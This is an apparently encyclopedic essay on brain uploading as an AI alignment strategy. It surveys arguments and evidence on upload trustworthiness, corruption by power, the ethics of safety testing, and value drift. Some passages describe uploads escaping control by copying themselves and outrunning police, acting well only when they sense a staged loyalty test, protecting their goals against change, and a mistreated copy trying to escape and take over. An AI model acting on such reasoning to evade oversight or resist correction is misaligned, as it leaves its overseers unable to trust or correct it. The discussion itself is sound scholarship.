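The 2025 post *Alignment as uploading with more steps* applies this view to AI alignment, the problem of building AI that shares the goals of the people it is meant to serve. Suppose a woman scans her brain and runs the copy at ten times her own speed. The copy would get far more done than she could, but it would presumably still love her children and wish her well. The post treats cases like this as proof that a more capable mind can share the goals of a less capable one, and suggests that there are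 essentially no other examples.

The author defines two versions of the claim:

- **Weak upload sufficiency:** most emulations would have some concern, however slight, for the person they were copied from.
- **Strong upload sufficiency:** near-perfect alignment between an emulation and its original is possible, even to the point where the emulation acts only on the wishes the original had before the upload.

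The author is confident of the weak version and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people but not others. The evidence comes mostly from introspection. The author does not expect to scheme against the original after being uploaded, but accepts that some copies might. Torture could turn almost any copy against its original, and a copy that ran 10,000 times faster than everything around it might go insane. The author also expects most copies to drift from their originals over time.

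Both definitions cover only how the copy treats its original. An upload devoted to its original might still seriously harm the original's rivals, just as many tyrants have cared about their families while harming other people. The author accepts this limit, rejects the idea that everyone shares a set of "human values", and aims only to match one AI to one person, so everyone else would need some other reason to trust the upload.

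### Why ordinary people behave

In an earlier essay, *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that uploads would not be aligned with humans because humans are not aligned with one another. He says nearly everyone wants food and safety for themselves, but wanting them just as much for other people is rare enough to have its own name, love. He cites locks, police forces and Joseph Stalin as evidence.

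Dearnaley grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, so an upload would be far less alien than a machine with a single inhuman goal. But people also behave well because they might be caught breaking the law, and because no individual is much stronger than everyone else combined. An upload could escape both restraints if it could run fast, back itself up and make copies. At 100 times human speed, it would have 25 years of its own time to respond to a three-month police investigation, and locking up one copy would not stop the others.

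He concludes that uploading cannot solve the alignment problem. He thinks only a well-aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload could enforce the law among uploads. Most uploads would need that protection as much as other people, because a dictator could use torture and mind control more effectively in a virtual world.

This argument depends on uploads being cheap to run. By the estimate given earlier, a detailed human emulation would cost about $64,000 an hour at normal speed, so a thousand copies would cost $64 million an hour. An upload could not multiply in secret at that price, and whoever paid the bill could switch it off. But if the cost halved every two years, it would fall to about $64 an hour in 20 years. The first upload might therefore be easy to control, and Dearnaley's worry would apply mainly to later ones. AI that designs better chips could make uploads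 cheap sooner.

### Whether power changes people or reveals them

The cruelty of many rulers in history does not show that power made them cruel, because cruel people may be more eager to seek power. Dearnaley himself calls autocrats "possibly a biased sample". Better evidence comes from people who got power or impunity without seeking it.

Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, studied diplomats at the United Nations in New York. Until late 2002, the city could not make them pay parking fines, and in five years they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets. Diplomats from Canada, Japan and the Scandinavian countries had none, while those from Kuwait averaged 249 each per year.

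Diplomats from more corrupt countries tended to have more unpaid tickets, even after Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income and region. The simple correlation was weak (about 0.18 in magnitude), and Kuwait ranked as less corrupt than average. Still, the pattern suggests that how people act when they can't be punished depends partly on habits they already have.

It also seems to change them. Diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was largest among those from the least corrupt countries. In late 2002, the city began taking the diplomatic licence plates of cars with several unpaid tickets. Violations fell by about 98%, and the Kuwaiti average dropped to 0.15 a year.

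Illegal parking is a petty offence, though, and a diplomat who ignores a ticket has no power over anyone. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, appointed some participants as leaders and let them decide how much money they and their followers would receive. For every 5 units a leader gained by taking more, the followers lost 6, which reduced the group's total.

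In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders behaved more selfishly when they had more followers or more options to choose from. The second experiment followed 240 participants over time. Those who scored higher on a personality test for honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but power still made them more selfish.

Bendahan and colleagues describe the leader's choice with a formula, which in simplified form is

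benefit = own money − c × (amount taken beyond what others consider fair)

Here c is how bad the leader feels about each unit taken beyond the fair amount, and the team assumes that c shrinks as the leader's power grows. Suppose each unit is worth 5 to the leader. If c is 7, each unit beyond the fair amount leaves the leader worse off by 2, so the leader takes only the fair amount. If power lowers c to 4, each extra unit brings a net gain of 1, so the leader takes as much as possible.

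In this model, the leader's wish for money never changes, but power weakens the discomfort that kept the leader from acting on it. If people work this way, power could corrupt even a perfect copy of a decent person.

In one experiment, corruption was highest among leaders who had both a lot of power and high testosterone. If that result holds up, engineers could make an upload more or less corruptible by adjusting its simulated hormones. But no other experiment is behind this result, and the sums of money involved were far smaller than anything a powerful upload could take.

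Reviews of the wider research are inconclusive. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes an analysis, led by Tyler Sabey, of more than 400 studies with nearly 270,000 participants. Power was associated with bolder behaviour, including both more helping and more aggression. Sabey compares power to caffeine and thinks it magnifies traits people already have.

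Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 results from 48 papers, covering 14,871 people. Most of the experiments briefly made people feel powerful, for example by having them recall a time when they had power. Overall, feeling powerful had no significant effect on how much people helped others. But when other people could see the behaviour, the average person who felt powerful was more helpful than about 77% of those who did not. When nobody could see it, those who felt powerful seemed somewhat less helpful, although that difference could be due to chance.

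The contrast between public and private behaviour would matter a great deal for uploads, but it rests on only 23 of the 106 results. The published table also lists more than a dozen effects as negative with confidence intervals entirely above zero, so either the signs or the intervals must be wrong. Other effects of feeling powerful have been hard to replicate. In one well-known experiment, feeling powerful improved people's golf putting, but two direct replications and several related tests, with 603 participants in total, found little or no effect.

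The diplomats and the appointed leaders are better evidence than these brief exercises, because their impunity or power was real. Their behaviour suggests that character affects how people use power at first, but that the chance of being caught matters at least as much. None of these people could copy themselves or think 100 times faster than the police, so an upload's behaviour could change far more than theirs did.

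### Whom to scan

One response is to choose carefully who is uploaded first. The honesty result suggests that a personality test would help a little at the start and less as time went on. A long record of using power well when nobody was watching would be more convincing, but unobserved behavior is hard to document. Early candidates might also be people rich enough to pay for the scan, or people who wanted the power it would bring. A committee could instead select for wisdom or skill in philosophy, but many people would reasonably object that the uploads did not represent them.

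Another response is to upload many different people so that they can restrain one another. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of turning out to be dangerous, independently of the others. With ten uploads,

chance of at least one dangerous upload = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

but the chance that six or more are dangerous is less than one in 300,000. A larger group almost guarantees a bad member and makes a bad majority very unlikely. This is how human societies cope with criminals, and it could work for uploads of roughly equal ability.

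The calculation fails if power corrupts nearly everyone, because the ten would tend to go wrong together. It also fails if one of them gets far ahead of the rest. Ten copies of one person would be a poor substitute for ten different people, since the copies would share their flaws.

A third response is to limit what uploads can do. Dearnaley suggests banning most of their special abilities, or allowing them only on conditions such as less mental privacy or close supervision by an aligned AI. He would also give each original person one vote, to be shared among all their copies. The parking study is encouraging because a credible penalty worked almost immediately on people who had ignored the rules for years.

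But somebody has to control the computer, and that person could abuse the upload. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, mentions the danger of having your mind run on a system controlled by someone who does not have your interests at heart. People who believe the upload would be them have even more reason to worry. Strict limits on uploads therefore shift the problem of trust to the people who enforce them.

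### Brain-like AI without human motives

So far this section has assumed that someone completes a faithful upload. Some people who worry about AI think that the research would do harm long before then. They reason as follows:

1. Researchers will get parts of the brain working well before they can emulate a whole one.
2. Some of these parts, such as the learning rules of the cortex, could help companies build more capable AI.
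3. AI companies have the money and staff to use such findings quickly.
4. The parts that make a brain intelligent may work before the parts that make a person kind.

The result could be AI that learns as well as a person but has no human motives. On this view, a complete emulation would be very valuable, but a half-finished project would do more harm than good. The fourth step is plausible, since the cortex may be easier to copy than the deeper regions involved in fear, hunger and affection.

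Using machine learning to fill in the missing parts could make things worse. Engineers can easily test whether a trained component makes the system better at a task, but they have no simple test of whether it makes the system more like a particular person. The result might behave like the person for 30 seconds and then grow stranger as its artificial learning rules change it.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* proposes training a program to imitate a person with the help of recordings from that person's brain. The trainers would gradually make the recordings more out of date, so that the program had to predict the person's choices instead of reading them off. The paper concedes that a program could become good at predicting someone through reasoning quite unlike that person's, and might then behave differently in new situations. To reduce this risk, the paper proposes training the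 program from scratch instead of starting from a large existing AI model.

Nick Bostrom made an earlier version of the by-product argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called AI that borrows from the brain "neuromorphic" and thought it could be more dangerous than AI that does not. He also pointed out that uploading would not remove the danger from AI, because someone would probably still build AI afterwards, and humanity would then have to get through two risky transitions.

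One reply to the by-product argument is that detailed brain maps have contributed little to AI so far, and today's leading systems did not need a human connectome. Another is that a working emulation of a piece of cortex would help AI companies only if it improved on what they already have. Proponents of the argument answer that neuroscience has contributed little because it has not got very far. The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million partly to look for the brain's core algorithm, so some investors expect a breakthrough. But if Flourish finds that algorithm, emulation research will have less left to reveal to AI developers.

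Researchers could also avoid studying how brains learn. Mapping might be fairly safe on its own, since biologists have had the worm's connectome for 40 years and have not worked out the worm's learning rules from it. A map of the regions behind human affection might help people build kinder AI. But without the learning rules, engineers could build only a copy that could not learn, which would be of little use for difficult work. A secret project could try to do everything at once, but it would need many scientists for many years, and some of its findings would probably leak.

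The argument is more convincing about which discoveries would come first than about how much harm they would do. Most forecasts suggest that AI as capable as people will arrive before anyone understands the cortex. If so, brain research will have had little chance to speed up AI development.

### When safety measures wrong the upload

If an upload is conscious, or has interests that matter morally for some other reason, the people who try to make it safe may mistreat it. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate the problem with Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company builds in 2080 from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts as an incoherent average of their brains, which the company adjusts through millions of years of simulated experience until Emma can think clearly.

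The company then tests Emma's safety by making her believe that she has escaped and watching whether she copies herself or attacks her enemies. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, changes her brain and tests her again. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs that the company commits, seven of which come fairly directly from safety measures.

| Safety measure | Purpose | Possible wrong |
|---|---|---|
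| Staged escapes | See how Emma acts when she thinks she is free | Deception |
| Constant monitoring of her thoughts | Catch hidden plans | Surveillance |
| Changing her goals until she passes | Remove dangerous aims | Brainwashing |
| Simulated grief or betrayal | Check that her values survive stress | Infliction of suffering |
| A sealed virtual world | Prevent escape | Confinement |
| Caps on her abilities | Prevent sudden gains in power | Stunting |
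| Deleting versions that fail | Keep dangerous copies out of use | Destruction |

The company also creates Emma for its own purposes, makes her work without fair pay and gives her no political voice.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company could not make up for all this by giving Emma plenty of pleasure as well. They borrow a reply from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who says that helping a colleague get a raise does not entitle you to punch her in the nose. Pleasure for the finished Emma would also do nothing for the earlier versions that the company deleted. Bradley and Saad also reject the defense that a less careful rival would treat emulations even worse, because if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they fear.

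Bradley and Saad's argument does not require certainty that software can be conscious, just as an airline should not fly a plane that has a 1% chance of crashing. They think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a person's below 1%. Even 1% is a lot here, because one stage of the testing lasts about ten million years from Emma's point of view, and 1% of that is 100,000 years.

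A real volunteer could agree to the tests before the scan. Emma, who is a blend of thousands of people rather than an upload, could not. People already agree to psychology experiments that involve some deception without knowing exactly what it will be. But the copy, not the volunteer, would undergo the tests, and it might change its mind on the first day. Bradley and Saad also want stronger proof of consent when a procedure harms one person to benefit others, as when someone gives a kidney to a stranger. The volunteer's consent could perhaps justify a week of staged tests, but it could hardly justify a thousand years of them.

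Bradley and Saad's list of wrongs includes several of Dearnaley's safeguards, such as less mental privacy and changes to make an upload better aligned. A commenter on Dearnaley's essay went further, writing that if humanity were desperate, engineers should edit and control an uploaded person, because neuroscientists know more about brains than anyone knows about artificial neural networks. The commenter also called this idea dystopian.

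Harsh treatment could also make an upload more dangerous. The hopeful view relies on our knowledge of human motives, and we know that people resent being imprisoned and lied to. Even according to the 2025 post, a copy forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over its original's life.

Some safeguards are easier to defend than others. Bradley and Saad would probably object to permanently capping an upload's abilities, but requiring it to run at human speed, with no extra copies, takes away nothing the original person had. This limit would also remove most of the advantages that worry Dearnaley. Editing an upload's values is much harder to justify, and it would remove the main reason for trusting an upload, which is that its motives are human ones we already understand.

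## How values could change after uploading

Even if an upload began as a perfect copy of a person, with exactly the same values, those values could change later. The upload might live for an extremely long time, face unfamiliar circumstances or edit its own mind. If people copied some uploads more than others, the typical values of uploads could also change, even if no individual upload's values did.

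### A thousand years in one year

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes in detail a future society of uploads, which he calls "ems." He expects a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. At that speed, an em would experience 122 years, the length of the longest documented human life, in about 45 days.

Hanson expects the cost of running an upload to rise in proportion to its speed, so a year of experience would cost the same at any speed. At the $64,000 an hour estimated earlier, a thousand years of experience would cost about $560 billion, far too much for the first uploads.

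Evidence about how people change comes from studies of ordinary lifetimes. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries. Over a lifetime, average personality traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often more. Yet when the team asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, the respondents rated personality as more stable than nearly everything else.

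There is less evidence about values. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of 1,209 German peace activists over 18 years and 19,566 members of the German public over 26 years. People's values kept changing up to the age of 40, though more slowly than in youth. Concern for others and attachment to order and tradition grew, while the desire for success and power declined. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen and colleagues), a 12-year Dutch study, also found changes in every generation, with the largest among the youngest adults.

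The Dutch paper lists three likely causes of value change in adults: events such as wars, personal milestones such as parenthood, and physical decline. An upload might never experience physical decline. If people come to value security partly because their bodies weaken, an upload with a permanently young virtual body might not come to value it.

An upload running a thousand times as fast as a person would live through 26 years, the length of the longer German survey, in less than ten days. Two simple models show why nobody can extend the results to a thousand years. Suppose that one of a person's values shifts at random each year, typically by 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the usual difference between people. If the shifts accumulate freely, then

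typical change after t years = 0.1 × √t

which is 0.5 after 25 years and 3.2 after 1,000. Now suppose that temperament also pulls the value 2% of the way back to its starting point each year. The typical change is then 0.4 after 25 years, but it levels off at about 0.5. A 25-year survey could easily fail to distinguish the two models. After a thousand years, though, one upload would still be much like the original and the other would be more extreme than almost anyone alive today.

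Hanson expects old minds to become inflexible. He thinks that after a few subjective centuries, uploads could no longer compete with younger ones and would retire and run at a much slower speed. An inflexible upload might keep its values very well, but the human evidence on whether minds become more fixed with age is mixed. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* reports that how people compare with one another on personality traits is most stable in late adulthood and becomes less stable in old age.

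### New circumstances

An upload might live in virtual reality, work alongside copies of itself and never need to eat. In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson argues from history that people's values would adapt to such a life. He points out that farming brought marriage, property, war and inequality, which conflicted with foragers' values. Industrial life would have offended many farmers, but both new ways of life prevailed.

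He also expects poverty to shape uploads' values. In the book's introduction and opening chapters, he argues that as people get richer they return to forager-like values such as leisure, variety and self-direction. Subsistence farmers put more weight on religion, conformity and hard work. Hanson expects most uploads to earn barely enough to pay for their hardware, so he thinks their values would become more like those of farmers.

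Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, wonders about these generalisations in his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib in 2016, sees "a largely constant human nature" and finds Shakespeare's characters at least as believable as modern ones. Hanson replies in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that little in the book depends on this point.

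Another difficulty with the historical argument is that foragers became farmers over many generations. Children grew up with the new customs, so nobody had to make the whole change in one lifetime. An upload would remember its old life and might go on judging the new one by it. The Guardian's reviewer, Steven Poole, similarly objected that the first uploads would have ordinary human minds, so they might regard deleting a copy as murder, as many people would.

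A related worry is that too few people would agree to a scan. Hanson replies that individuals vary a great deal and the economy needs only a few volunteers. He may well be right, but the new society's values would then come from the selection of unusual people, which is weak evidence that an ordinary person would come to accept deletion.

### Editing one's own mind

An upload could also change itself on purpose. Hanson expects only a limited set of "tweaks", because brains are too complicated to redesign. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that even these could be powerful. Many would work like psychiatric drugs, but engineers could apply them to one small part of the brain without harming a body, and could restore a saved copy if something went wrong.

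An upload would arguably protect its values, because people judge their options by the values they have now. Suppose a woman could edit her mind so that she no longer cared about her brother. She would not miss him afterwards, but she cares about him today and can see that the edit would leave him without a sister who helps him, so she refuses. The same reasoning applies to anything else she cares about. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls this tendency to protect one's current values "goal-content integrity" and expects many advanced AI systems to have it.

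But people often welcome changes in what they care about. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and couples have children knowing that their priorities will change. Someone who suspects that some of her values are mistaken has a reason, by her present values, to let them change. The argument therefore works best for an agent with fixed goals and no doubts about them, and few people are like that.

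People also can't reliably foresee what a change will do. The Americans in Wright's survey underestimated how much personality changes even in ordinary life, and nobody would have experience with a new edit. An upload that removed its fear of rejection to become bolder might discover that the fear had also made it tactful.

Small edits could add up to a change that the original would have refused. Suppose that each edit improves concentration but reduces concern for strangers by 1%. After 100 edits,

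0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

so the upload has a little over a third of its original concern left. It would also have judged the last edits by values that the earlier ones had already altered.

Edits to the brain's reward system are the most worrying. In *Embracing competitive developments*, Koene (2011) expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms to get more reward, and warns that a mind without a fixed purpose could become nihilistic. Alexander points out that an upload that could turn on its own pleasure with a switch would have little need for leisure. If its employer controlled the switch, the upload might never want to think about anything except its work.

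### Which uploads get copied

Selection heavily shapes the population of uploads in Hanson's society. An employer could train one excellent worker and make a million copies, so competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an upload. He expects most uploads to be copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the available jobs. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, they would be of people at the peak of their careers. Later scans would be of younger people who could learn more.

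He expects competition to favour particular attitudes:

| Subject | Attitude | Hanson's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Uploads are workaholics, perhaps working 12 hours of each subjective day | Wages barely cover the cost of hardware |
| Death | They accept the end of a short-lived copy as something they choose not to remember | Making a copy for one task and then ending it cuts costs by a factor of two or three |
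| Sex and romance | Some suppress their sexuality, but most probably still want partners | Uploads reproduce by copying |
| Family | They seldom raise children, and trust their "clan", the other copies of the same person, more than people trust relatives | One childhood can supply many workers |
| Religion | They are more religious than people in rich countries | They are poor, and religious people tend to be more productive |

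Even so, Hanson expects uploads to stay recognisably human, with friends, lovers, pride and shame. He thinks engineers would not understand the brain well enough to remove a major capacity without damaging others, so they would more often weaken an inclination, such as the desire for art, sex or parenthood. He expects the longest-lasting human traits to be those shared with most other mammals, those that support social life, and those that serve as common standards.

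Selection can be powerful even when the advantage is tiny. Suppose that two kinds of upload start in equal numbers. One keeps in touch with old friends. The other does not, and the time it saves lets it make 2% more copies in each round of copying. After 350 rounds,

1.02³⁵⁰ ≈ 1,023

so there are about a thousand friendless uploads for every sociable one. If each round took a day, this would happen in less than a year. With an advantage of only 0.2%, the ratio after 350 rounds would be about two to one.

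No individual upload's values have changed in this example, so testing individuals for drift would find none. Exact copying also passes on a trait far more reliably than having children does. But the calculation assumes that the advantage lasts, and it could disappear or reverse if friendless uploads burned out or customers preferred friendlier ones.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition could favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies willing to die for a shared purpose. Such a group could save an upload when it is most alert, make a fresh copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold. The group could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest.

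Some people's beliefs might already allow them to accept deletion as uploads. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. When wages are near subsistence, even a modest gain in productivity would let such groups outbid other uploads for computers.

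Their attitude to death would also affect war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attackers. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism might attack anyway because it could replace its losses by making new copies.

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that large groups seldom share values as closely as small teams do, and that finding and correcting disagreements could be expensive. A group that kept returning to one saved copy would also lose the different skills its members had learned. He thinks contracts could achieve most of the same gains, because an upload could agree to the terms of a copy's life before making the copy.

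Hanson's objections are good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world. But on either view, competition favours uploads that don't mind ending after a short task, an attitude that most people today would probably find disturbing.

### Objections to Hanson's forecast

Caplan's main objection is psychological. He asks why employers who can choose whom to copy wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, who serve without complaint. In a later Econlib post (2016), he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend money frightening them.

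Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He later read about the economics of slavery and still found no support for Caplan's claim, according to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*. When Caplan checked random pages of *The Age of Em*, Hanson counted 12 substantive disagreements among 19 claims, and half of the 12 came from this dispute.

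Neither side has direct evidence. Hanson relies on evidence about modern workers, who can usually resign, but an upload could not resign if its owner controlled its computer. Docile workers might be bad at jobs that need initiative, so the answer may depend on the job.

The growth rate of an upload economy is also disputed. Hanson estimates that the economy would double about once a month, based partly on how quickly factories could reproduce their own machinery and partly on how growth sped up in earlier eras. Caplan expects regulation and shortages of land and resources to prevent this, and would be amazed if uploads even doubled the present annual growth rate. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, finds some of Hanson's extrapolations strained, such as a claim about upload cities that Hanson supports with a popular article on Amazon's data centres. Slower growth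 would delay selection but not stop it.

A bigger problem is that Hanson assumes other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive. AGI now seems likely to come first. If AI could do the same jobs more cheaply, employers would have little reason to copy people by the million. Selection would then depend on who paid to run uploads and why. For example, a family that wanted its grandmother back would choose her regardless of how many hours she was willing to work.

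Alexander worries that competition would go further than Hanson describes. If removing leisure makes workers more productive, removing their remaining interests might too, until the economy was still growing but nobody in it had anything to enjoy.

### Change the earlier self would accept

Value drift can also be an improvement. An upload might start out despising foreigners, make foreign friends and stop. Whether a change is welcome depends partly on whom we ask:

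| | Later self approves | Later self disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier self would approve** | It has become more patient | It made itself more ambitious and regrets it |
| **Earlier self would disapprove** | It has stopped loving its children and is glad of the free time | It gambles compulsively |

The hardest case is an uploaded parent who is glad to have stopped loving their children. The parent's approval is poor evidence that the change was good, because the change may have produced the approval. But a person's disapproval before a change can't settle every case either, since it might come from prejudice.

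Hanson asks readers to look at the uploads' world from the uploads' point of view before rejecting it. Alexander objects to people who approve in advance of whatever values the future brings, because they usually imagine values only slightly more progressive than their own. A reasonable compromise is to tell the earlier self both what changed and how. That self might accept a change that came from new facts or long friendships, but reject the same change if an employer had caused it by adjusting the upload's rewards.

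### Safeguards against drift

| Safeguard | What it could detect or slow | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored earlier copies | Changes that the earlier self rejects, including bad edits | Mistakes already present in the first copy |
| Comparison with the original person | Changes in the upload but not in the person | Changes that both have undergone |
| Limits on speed | Drift from a very long subjective life | Sudden edits and the effects of new circumstances |
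| Limits on copying | Selection among uploads | Changes within a single upload |

Hanson thinks uploads could afford to store a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. Engineers could wake an early copy once a year and ask it to judge the current one. They should use the first copy each time, because comparisons with the previous year's copy could miss gradual change. Suppose their tests detect only changes of more than 5 points, and a value moves 4 points a year. Year-to-year comparisons would never detect the change, although the value would have moved 40 points in ten years. The early copy would also need time to understand the later one's reasons, and it might begin to change as it learned.

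An upload can be compared with the original person only if that person survives the scan. Even then, the person would keep changing too, so a difference between their values would not show whose had drifted. Comparison would also be harder if the upload ran much faster than the person. At a thousand times the speed, an hour's conversation would last nearly six weeks for the upload.

Shulman suggests that engineers could also stage temptations to test an upload's loyalty. Hanson expects uploads to know about such tests and to behave especially well whenever something unusual happens. That might make them more reliable in a real emergency, but it would also make the tests a poor guide to how they normally behave.

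Running uploads at human speed would keep them within the range of experience that psychologists have studied, at least for the first few decades. Limits on copying would slow selection. With one round of copying a year, the 2% advantage would take 350 years to produce the thousandfold ratio. But Hanson warns that such limits need strong enforcement everywhere, because patchy enforcement favours whoever is best at evading it.

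In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon describes work with Shulman in which emulation is an unstable stage that might help people build safe AI. If so, the safeguards might need to last only until safe AI was built.

Shulman proposes staffing the police with copies of one carefully tested upload and repeatedly replacing them with fresh copies from the same file. This would stop their values from drifting, but every officer would have any fault the tests missed.
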